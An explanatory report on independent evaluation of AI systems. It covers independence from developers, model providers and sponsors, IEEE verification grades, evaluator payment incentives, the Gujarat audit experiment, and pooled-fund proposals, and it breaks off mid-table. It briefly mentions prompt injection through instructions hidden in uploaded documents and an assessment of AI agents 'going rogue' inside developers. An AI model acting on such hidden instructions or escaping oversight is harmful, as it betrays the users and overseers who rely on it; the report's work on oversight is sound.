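# Independent evaluation of AI systems: separation from developers and sponsors, verifier interfaces, and disagreement between verifiers

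## Who an evaluator must be independent of, and in what ways

Independent evaluation of an AI system is testing or review by people whose judgment neither the system's developer nor anyone else with a stake in the result can steer. Testing may mean running a model through a standard set of problems (benchmarking), attacking it to find failures (red-teaming) or studying its behavior in one line of work, such as medicine. A review instead examines the developer's records, safeguards and staff. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, buyers use them to choose products, and several US states have begun to write outside evaluation into law. The central difficulty is that the party being examined usually knows more than the examiner and often pays the examiner, a problem that older fields such as financial auditing and weapons testing have long faced.

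*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the organizations that supply the test's infrastructure. Infrastructure suppliers matter because much AI testing runs on computers, accounts and models that belong to someone other than the evaluator. Calling an evaluator independent is therefore incomplete without saying of whom and in what respects.

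### The parties, and an invented example

Writers on this subject use the same terms in several ways, so this section relies on working definitions. An evaluator is an organization or team that tests or reviews an AI system and reports what it found. A verifier is anything that returns a verdict on a stated claim, including an evaluator, a single reviewer, or an automated grader that marks a model's answers. The capability owner is the party that built or operates the system under assessment and is responsible for what it can do. The model provider trains and serves the AI model the system runs on. The program sponsor, which may be an agency, a foundation or an investor, funds the project or the evaluation and has an interest in the outcome.

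One company often fills two of these roles. When OpenAI invites an outside group to test a new model, OpenAI is both capability owner and model provider. The roles separate once somebody else builds on the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "frontier companies", which train general-purpose models, and organizations that adopt tools made by others.

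In a hypothetical case with four separate parties, a state housing agency funds an AI agent, a system in which a model works through a task in many steps and can operate other software. The agent will read applications for rent assistance, look up income records and approve simple cases by itself. A contractor builds it on a model that a commercial laboratory trains and serves over the internet. The agency uses the project's budget to hire an evaluator to assess whether the agent is safe to deploy.

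| Party | What it wants from the verdict | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor (capability owner) | A quick pass, because its final payment depends on acceptance; failing that, a fault in the model | Access to the agent, its code and its logs; the date on which a testable version exists; consent to publish what it calls confidential |
| Laboratory (model provider) | Nothing that would worry its other customers; failing that, a fault in the contractor's software | Access to the model, including the version and the number of queries; terms of use that may restrict testing or publication |
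| Agency (program sponsor) | Usually a pass, because it has announced the agent and spent the money; sometimes a fail, if it wants to leave the contract | The fee and any repeat business; the scope of the question; the deadline; release of the report |

Some of these interests conflict. The contractor and the laboratory would each prefer that the other be blamed for a failure, so an evaluator that is independent only of the contractor can still be influenced by the laboratory, with which it may have no contract. Limiting the scope is probably the least visible of these ways to influence an evaluation. If the agency asks only whether the agent calculates assistance correctly, the evaluator can answer truthfully without testing whether an applicant can mislead the agent with instructions hidden in an uploaded document.

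The verdict also does not include the decision to deploy, which stays with the agency. Kalkar and colleagues would avoid the word "verdict" because they want findings to count as evidence, with regulators, courts, insurers and buyers deciding what to do about them. This disagreement is about vocabulary, since under either usage the evaluator does not launch or cancel the agent.

### First-, second- and third-party assessment

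Professionals who check products against requirements classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, an organization checks its own work. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with an interest in using the product checks it. In a third-party assessment, the checker is neither the maker nor a user. The contractor's own tests of the housing agent are first-party, the agency's acceptance tests are second-party, and the evaluator's work is meant to be third-party.

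In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), written after a round of public comment, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would and often do not publish the results. NTIA did not see compulsory publication as an easy remedy, since some commenters warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish what they found. It also saw advantages in self-assessment. Companies already have the relevant material, their internal methods were more mature than external ones at the time, and outside evaluators often start from the internal work.

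A "third-party" evaluator is outside both the contractor and the agency, but the term does not establish who chose the evaluator, who pays it or whose tests it runs. In the example, the evaluator is paid by the agency, which has a project to defend.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers divide independence more finely for systems whose failure can kill people. They call the outside check independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification establishes that software matches its specification, and validation that it does the job its users need. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on Space Shuttle software by a committee of the US National Research Council, sets out three kinds of independence. IEEE (2005), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, gives nearly the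 same definitions in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, but in an informative annex rather than among the standard's requirements.

Technical independence means that the people who check the software had no part in developing it, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. If a separate tool would cost too much, they may share the developer's after testing that it does not hide the errors they are looking for. An evaluator of the housing agent that borrowed the contractor's harness (the software that gives a model tools and instructions during a test and collects its answers) could plant a few known failures and check whether the harness reported them.

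Managerial independence means that responsibility for the check lies outside both the development organization and the program's management. The checking team chooses which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, when to work and which problems to pursue. It delivers its findings to the developers and the program's managers at the same time, and under IEEE's definition the developers may not require that they approve the findings first. Managerial independence is also called "organizational independence", a more natural name for AI evaluators because most of them are separate organizations.

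Financial independence concerns who controls the evaluator's budget. IEEE asks that this be an organization independent of the developer. The committee asks for an organization outside both the contractor and the program teams that develop the system. Both aim to prevent anyone from diverting the evaluator's funds or using them to apply pressure. The housing agency may pay the evaluator from its project budget under IEEE's definition, but probably not under the committee's. Neither definition covers the evaluator's hope of winning another contract, so for a commercial evaluator, financial independence must also mean that its income does not depend on what it finds.

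IEEE grades five common arrangements on the three kinds of independence.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organization | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate company that reports to the prime contractor running the whole development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organization working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
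| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, alongside the development team, checking that it follows procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Modified IV&V lacks full managerial independence and integrated IV&V lacks full technical independence, but each keeps the other two kinds. The committee found that the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent but not fully financially independent. It reported to the center's director and not to the Shuttle program, but part of its funding for this work came from the program.

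The grades are experienced engineers' judgments, not measurements of how many errors each arrangement catches. The committee, for example, rated the modified form lower than IEEE did because the organization that directs the developers also directs and funds the checking team. IEEE considers a separate budget enough to protect the team's funding.

Separating evaluators from developers has a drawback as well as benefits. Air Force representatives told the committee that independent checking had caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that findings arrived later when the checking team was further from daily development. The integrated form exists for this reason. It most closely resembles what AI companies in 2026 call embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. IEEE, however, uses "embedded" for checking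 by the developer's own staff, which it grades weakest in every column, so readers who move between the two literatures can easily be misled.

The definitions and grades above come from the 2004 edition. IEEE (2025) has since published the 1012-2024 edition, which replaces the 2016 one and covers systems and hardware as well as software. Anyone drafting a contract should take the wording from the current edition.

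### The supplier of the model

The definitions from software engineering cover a developer and a program office, but have no separate category for the laboratory in the housing example, whose model is part of a product that another company built. The closest equivalent in IEEE's 2004 edition is the supplier of reused software for which the usual design documents are unavailable. IEEE advises using substitutes for those documents, such as testing the software purely from the outside or reviewing the supplier's own test results. It notes that outside testing misses errors that do not show in the outputs, and that a review of the supplier's results is "not a totally independent analysis". An evaluator of the housing agent has much the same choice when the laboratory offers only query access and a published safety report.

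Adan and colleagues found some evidence that dependence on suppliers limits evaluators in practice. They examined documents from twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025, and distinguished authority over design (who decides what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access). Evaluators with authority over design but not infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. In a 2025 joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, for example, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count being able to continue without risk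 to one's infrastructure as part of independence. Their way of classifying funding is still a useful rule of thumb. They regard a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the funded period, but computing credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can withdraw them.

### What independence does not guarantee

Auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact when it bases its judgment only on the evidence. It is independent in appearance when an outsider who knew of its contracts and investments would see no reason to doubt that. Readers of a report cannot inspect how the evaluator reached its judgment, so they have to rely mostly on appearance.

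Financial ties to a developer and biased judgment can each occur without the other. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group, and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter to significant commercial ties of this kind. Their objection would stand even if every judgment Accenture made were sound. The opposite case is harder to detect. Kalkar and colleagues cite work from the Center for Democracy & Technology on evaluators who share social circles and schools of thought with company staff. Such an evaluator could pass every financial test of independence and still miss the same problems as the staff.

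Competence is separate from independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as distinct needs, and includes in expertise an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. An accounting firm with no tie to any party in the housing example might be unable to tell whether a good result came from a safe agent or a badly designed test. The two needs are also hard to meet together, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators they contract.

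Finally, an evaluator can be wholly independent and still see too little to conclude anything. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state Auditor General's office asked for data, the agency failed to supply complete, credible data on time, and the audits suffered. Making the auditor more independent of the agency would not have helped. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators return "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding what the test requires. For the housing agent, the report would list the claims the evaluator confirmed, those it refuted and those it could not settle because the laboratory or the contractor withheld evidence.

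### The position in late 2026

Most outside evaluation of leading models happens because the developer invites it or pays for it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how the developer controls the terms in both cases. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and that METR would publish its results. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

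Developers have most of the means of influence over evaluators described in the housing example. They choose the evaluators, and the engagements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months under "scoped rules of access", though with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

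Control over publication is the most contested way developers can influence evaluators. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential material but does not seek to approve whole reports. US law does little so far to change these terms. Illinois has made annual third-party audits compulsory for large frontier developers, but only from 2028.

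## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

When a company hires and pays its own evaluator, reports tend to become too favorable in three steps, and only the last requires anyone to behave badly. First, evaluators differ in how hard they push a system and how they read a doubtful result, so a company that can choose among them has reason to pick one it expects to be lenient. Second, evaluators that return clean reports win repeat contracts while stricter ones lose work, so the market becomes more lenient even if no evaluator changes its methods. Third, the remaining evaluators learn which reports bring in money, and some resolve doubts in the client's favor while a few fabricate results.

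### When a false clean report pays

A rough model, with invented figures, illustrates when that last step becomes tempting. Suppose that the contractor in the housing example hires the evaluator itself, and that it builds similar agents for other states and needs an evaluation of each. The evaluator finds a serious fault. Hiding the fault pays when

d × F > p × L

Here F is the future fees the evaluator expects from this client, and d is the added chance of losing them if it reports the fault. The chance that somebody exposes the false report is p, and L is the loss the evaluator would then suffer through lost clients, lawsuits or a lost license.

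Suppose F is $4 million, d is 0.5, p is 0.1 and L is $10 million. A false report then gains the evaluator $2 million (dF) against an expected loss of $1 million (pL), for a net gain of $1 million. If an outside body assigns evaluators at random, an adverse finding no longer affects whether this evaluator works for the contractor again, so d and the gain from a false report both fall to zero. If the contractor still chooses the evaluator but a second team re-checks enough reports to raise p to 0.3, the expected loss rises to $3 million, which exceeds the $2 million gain.

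Either remedy looks sufficient so far, but an evaluator that invents its results also saves the cost of testing. Suppose honest testing costs $1.5 million.

| Arrangement | Gain from a false report | Gain if the evaluator also skips the testing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, few re-checks | $2m | $3.5m | $1m |
| Random assignment, few re-checks | $0 | $1.5m | $1m |
| Client chooses, more re-checks | $2m | $3.5m | $3m |
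| Random assignment, more re-checks | $0 | $1.5m | $3m |

Only the last arrangement makes honest reporting more profitable in both columns. Random assignment alone removes the evaluator's incentive to please the client but gives it no incentive to do the work. With re-checks alone, the financial advantage of honesty depends on how much the client is worth in future fees. A client worth $8 million would make the false report profitable again, even for an evaluator that does all the testing.

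Real values are hard to guess, and in AI evaluation some of them probably favor leniency. Kalkar and colleagues point out that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist yet, so L consists mostly of reputation. Exposure is also unlikely if no second team can access the same version of the model. F should include fees from other clients, because a reputation for leniency attracts them too. A rule that makes a client change evaluators every few years therefore does not bring d to zero.

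The model also assumes that auditors decide how lenient to be by weighing their incentives, which may not be true. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try. If so, changing the incentives might achieve little.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of that question comes from pollution control. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked strict: audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

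Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. This suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. In the model's terms, L was nominally large but p was close to zero.

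Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random, 233 plants, and changed the terms of the audit there in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
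- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy as measured by these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

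The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare reported and actual levels under both sets of terms.

Under the old terms, auditors routinely reported false readings. They reported dust from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at 7% of plants, while the re-checks found it above the limit at 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion, compared with only 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

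The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but at the plants with assigned auditors, 39% of reported dust figures still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both the old and new terms at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant where the terms had changed, so the arrival of firms that were more honest cannot explain the change in reporting. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' figures directly with the re-checks, the estimate pointed in the same direction but was too imprecise to be strong evidence by itself. Together, the results suggest that most of the false reporting came from the terms of employment, not from the auditors' character or from a bias that incentives could not change.

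Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the board enforced the rules, since it seldom closed a plant or cut off its power unless readings were far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The evidence on reporting is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence on emissions.

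The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant received all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, for much the same reasons as in the model. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. An assigned auditor could not afford to take the samples without a fee that covered the cost.

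There is suggestive evidence about individual parts of the treatment, though none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors whose work at an ordinary plant had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at other ordinary plants, presumably because they now thought another re-check was possible.

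Duflo and colleagues estimate that, for each plant, the package cost about $1,300 extra and prevented about $7,300 worth of harm, though they call these figures far from definitive. 3ie, a funder of impact evaluations that helped pay for the study, counts an improvement in Gujarat's audit system among the study's effects.

Much of this should carry over to AI, but re-checking will be harder. A second team can measure a chimney in a day with standard instruments. Repeating an evaluation of the housing agent would require the same version of the model and comparable tools and effort, and two honest teams might still get different answers. Evaluators also need time to learn a complex system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor has to put effort into understanding a client, as in financial auditing.

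### Credit ratings and shopping for a verdict

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Investors relied on top grades for securities backed by risky loans, and those securities lost much of their value when house prices fell.

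Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarize connect payment with the grades more directly. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger F. Neither study assigned payment at random or establishes how much of the collapse was due to payment. They are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they come from a market with large, well-known firms that had reputations to protect.

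A developer that commissions several evaluations and publishes only the most favorable one can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an unsafe system goes to three evaluators, each with a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three catch the problem is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the chance that at least one clears the system is 48.8%. With five evaluators, that chance rises to 67%.

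Shopping for evaluators also makes a clean report less convincing when the system is safe. Suppose each evaluator independently clears a safe system 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and a reader initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A clean report from one assigned evaluator should raise the reader's confidence that the system is safe to about 82%. If the developer tried three evaluators and showed only the best result, the report should raise it to only about 67%.

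These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. Evaluators that run the same tests tend to miss the same things, and if their errors coincided completely, the chance of a wrong clearance would stay at 20% however many the developer tried. Shopping therefore helps the developer most when evaluators use different methods, although such variety is otherwise a good reason to have several evaluators.

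Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would remove much of the advantage, but it would not catch a developer that sounds out evaluators informally and then hires only the most encouraging one. Paying in advance has a similar limit. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment up front. A bank could no longer withhold the fee for an unwelcome rating, but it could still take its next security to another agency.

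### Other ways to pay

The main alternatives differ in who selects the evaluator as well as in where the money comes from.

| Who pays | Who chooses | How an adverse report could cost the evaluator | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | The client | The client hires someone else | Leniency wins business |
| The client | A regulator or other outside body | Hardly at all, if the fee is fixed beforehand | Somebody needs authority to assign |
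| Many companies, through a levy | An independent fund | Only if companies gain influence over the fund | Needs a law to be dependable |
| A buyer or insurer | The buyer or insurer | Little, if the payer would bear the losses from a failure | The payer may not be able to get access |
| A foundation or other donors | Usually the evaluator, if the developer agrees | The developer can withdraw access; a donor can lose interest | Unpredictable money, often from few donors |
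| The state | A public agency | Through political pressure or budget cuts | Limits on pay; changes of government |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, already uses the second arrangement. It can require a firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the authority can appoint the reviewer itself. This takes the choice away from the firm without requiring new public funding, and an AI regulator could easily copy it if it had the power. But the authority can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, which brings back part of the original problem.

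Insurers have perhaps the best reason of any payer to want an accurate answer, because they lose money when a system is worse than reported. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV grew out of an association that both inspected and insured. According to Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), more than twenty entrepreneurs founded it to cover steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurance can do as much for AI yet, because the largest potential losses are global and it is often unclear who would be liable for them.

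Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects large buyers, insurers and investors to begin demanding audits of AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). This demand would help evaluators find work, but it would not make them more independent if the buyer only asked for a certificate and let the developer choose who issued it.

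### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so that the fund would grow with the industry. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare with what large listed companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would administer the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. Evaluators would have to change clients after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

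A fund of this kind could start without legislation, but it would depend on voluntary contributions from the companies it was meant to scrutinize, and any of them could stop paying after a damaging report.

Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that the law require AI companies to pay fees in advance into a fund that neither companies nor evaluators help govern. The fees would reflect the expected work. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator within that body would collect the fees and assign the evaluations.

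An assignment would work roughly as follows. Qualified evaluators submit a plan, and an allocation committee first checks their expertise, security and staffing. It compares prices only among those that pass, and if several qualify, it uses rotation or open competition to spread the work. The company may object that the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it may not pick a replacement. The evaluator receives its fee in stages as it completes data collection, hands over its evidence and submits its final assessment. It earns nothing extra for a favorable report or for finding more failures. The administrator does not see the findings, because knowing them might affect its later choices.

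The proposal has counterparts to most of the Gujarat package. The qualifying body would examine a mix of randomly selected, high-stakes and disputed evaluations, and the results would count when evaluators bid for later work. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The main difference is that a committee would choose among bidders, whereas Duflo and colleagues used a lottery. Evaluators would no longer need to please the companies, but their future income would depend on the committee, so they might tailor their reports to its preferences. A lottery among the qualified bidders would reduce that risk but would sometimes pass over the best team.

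Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing institutions, which are better precedents for collecting money than for assigning evaluators. In the United States, public companies must pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, but the companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. The audited party did the same in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of. Drug companies pay fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but the FDA is a government agency, and a disappointed company can't turn to a competing reviewer.

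The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on user content, is an example of the voluntary route. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years. The trustees must consent before a member's contract ends, so Meta cannot easily remove a critic. But the board relies on Meta to replenish the trust, so the irrevocable gift protects it only until the money runs out.

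### What evaluators accept today

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its income comes mainly from grants and donations, with a small part from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does, however, use "significant free tokens", meaning that it runs models without paying the usual charge.

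Refusing fees reduces d × F, but not to zero. For an evaluator like METR, F still includes free use of models and, probably more important, future invitations to examine unreleased ones. A developer that dislikes a report can withdraw both. Rules that require developers to provide free access would reduce this leverage, and developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already expected to provide such access in some cases.

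AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, accepts more than METR does. Brundage co-founded it to promote audits and develop standards for them. It plans pilot projects but does not intend to become a regular auditor. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its money comes from foundations, companies and individuals, including several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, and that no donor provides a majority. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits to use their models. Kahn reports that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for two years' work.

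Brundage regards the AI company employees who donate as insiders who would welcome more accountability, and he may well be right. But many AI company employees also own shares in their employer, and an outsider can't tell which matters more to them. METR's ban is easier to defend in public because nobody has to judge the donors' motives. Another AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, also has an interest in auditing, because it is an insurer that writes its own standards and wants auditors to check compliance with them.

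In January 2026, Apollo Research left its nonprofit fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly. It was also setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. An evaluator that sells products may one day want to sell them to a company it is assessing. Some professions address this kind of conflict by restricting what auditors can sell to their clients.

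Two months earlier, Apollo Research had committed in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality. The commitment is welcome, but it cannot change the incentives that produce such a race. It would help readers of an Apollo report more to know what share of Apollo's revenue comes from the assessed developer and whether that developer or its investors own any of Apollo. Readers would also benefit from knowing about staff shareholdings, since evaluators hired from AI companies may still hold shares that they cannot yet sell.

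Relying on donors avoids these questions but can leave several evaluators dependent on the same funder. Epoch AI's *Our funding* records that the nonprofit, which studies AI progress and runs benchmarks, received $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The same foundation supports AVERI and, under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, made a start-up grant to Apollo (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Coefficient Giving is not a developer, and nothing suggests that it interferes with findings. But if one funder supports much of a small field, its views about which risks matter will influence what evaluators test, and a change in its priorities could close several of them at once.

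### Whether to let clients pay for now

The usual objection to levies is that they take too long. Legislatures would have to pass a law, and then somebody would have to set up the fund, write its rules and decide which evaluators qualify. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design do not exist. Developers have money and need testing now. Their fees would let evaluators hire people and gain experience, so that a later levy would have established evaluators to fund.

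The need to hire skilled staff makes this a serious argument. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that judging companies' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work at those companies, so METR must compete with them for talent. Grants may not keep up with what the companies pay. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

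The Gujarat experiment offers some support for starting with client payment. The audit firms there had developed in a market where plants paid them for false reports, yet many of the same firms used the skills they had acquired there to report far more accurately as soon as the terms changed. More firms also wanted to join the new scheme than it had work for, so the fear that a fixed fee would deter evaluators looks exaggerated.

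But Gujarat also shows that having many auditors in a market does not ensure that they do the work. The state had dozens of certified firms, and competition among them had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Brundage has a similar worry about AI, that auditors will turn out large numbers of poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. Firms that make their money from quick, cheap reports have little reason to learn difficult tests, so client payment may build the wrong kind of capacity. The market had not corrected the problem in Gujarat, even though the scheme had been running for thirteen years when the experiment began.

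Evaluators can also get access without being paid by the companies they evaluate. METR takes no money from AI companies, but according to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in its pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents go rogue inside the companies developing them.

Separating the choice of evaluator from payment would resolve much of the disagreement. A levy needs legislation, but developers could agree now to pay a fee fixed in advance and let an outside body assign their evaluators. They could also set aside part of the money for re-checks and publish a list of every evaluation they commission. The arrangement would be voluntary, so a developer could leave after a bad report, but it would have to do so publicly. Evaluators could grow on developers' money without competing for their approval. If developers agree to pay for outside evaluation but refuse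 to give up the choice of evaluator, the time it takes to set up a levy is probably not their main concern.

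## Management, staff and control of the report

Paying an evaluator a fixed fee and having an outside party assign it removes its main reasons to flatter a developer. The developer can still get a flattering report if it decides what the evaluator may examine or which findings to publish. Organizational independence therefore depends on who sets the scope of the evaluation, who hires and promotes the evaluator's staff, what else the evaluator sells, and who decides what to publish.

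### Scope

In the housing example, the agency could keep an awkward subject out of the report by not asking about it. Kalkar and colleagues propose leaving the scope largely to the evaluator. Before testing starts, the evaluator would write a plan that names the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence required. An oversight body would judge whether the requests for information were proportionate to the risk. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator would decide.

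A plan written in advance stops the contractor from quietly dropping the test for instructions hidden in uploaded documents after hearing that early trials went badly. It also stops the evaluator from trying dozens of attacks and presenting the one that worked as the test it had planned all along. If each of forty independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, even a harmless agent will set off at least one about 87% of the time.

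Evaluators need room to investigate unexpected results, so Kalkar and colleagues ask them to report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also want a set procedure for requesting more access during an evaluation. They acknowledge that such requests make it harder for the developer to predict the security burden, and that the evaluator and developer may disagree about whether a request is necessary.

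Many large companies already have internal audit departments that check the company's own controls, and the managers being audited do not decide what these departments examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the head of internal audit proposes a plan and the board of directors approves it, so a product's managers cannot exclude their own department from it. But the board has its own interest in the product's success. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes standards for outside audits of leading AI companies, considers internal audit alone too weak to count as independent.

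### Hiring and promotion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, where they work for years. Federal rules require the operator to give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and forbid the operator's staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission hires the inspectors, pays them and decides whether to promote them. A plant manager can complain to the commission about an inspector but has no say over the inspector's salary.

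AI evaluators who work in a developer's offices need the same protection, and security vetting could undermine it. A developer has good reason to check anyone who will see unreleased models. But if it does the vetting itself, it can reject a demanding evaluator without explaining why, and the evaluator's managers will learn not to send such people. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body, or a third party it trusts, do the vetting. The developer should still be able to object that someone is unqualified, since an evaluation organization could otherwise win work on the reputation of its senior staff and then send beginners.

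### Five rules for staff and services

| Rule | Threat it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
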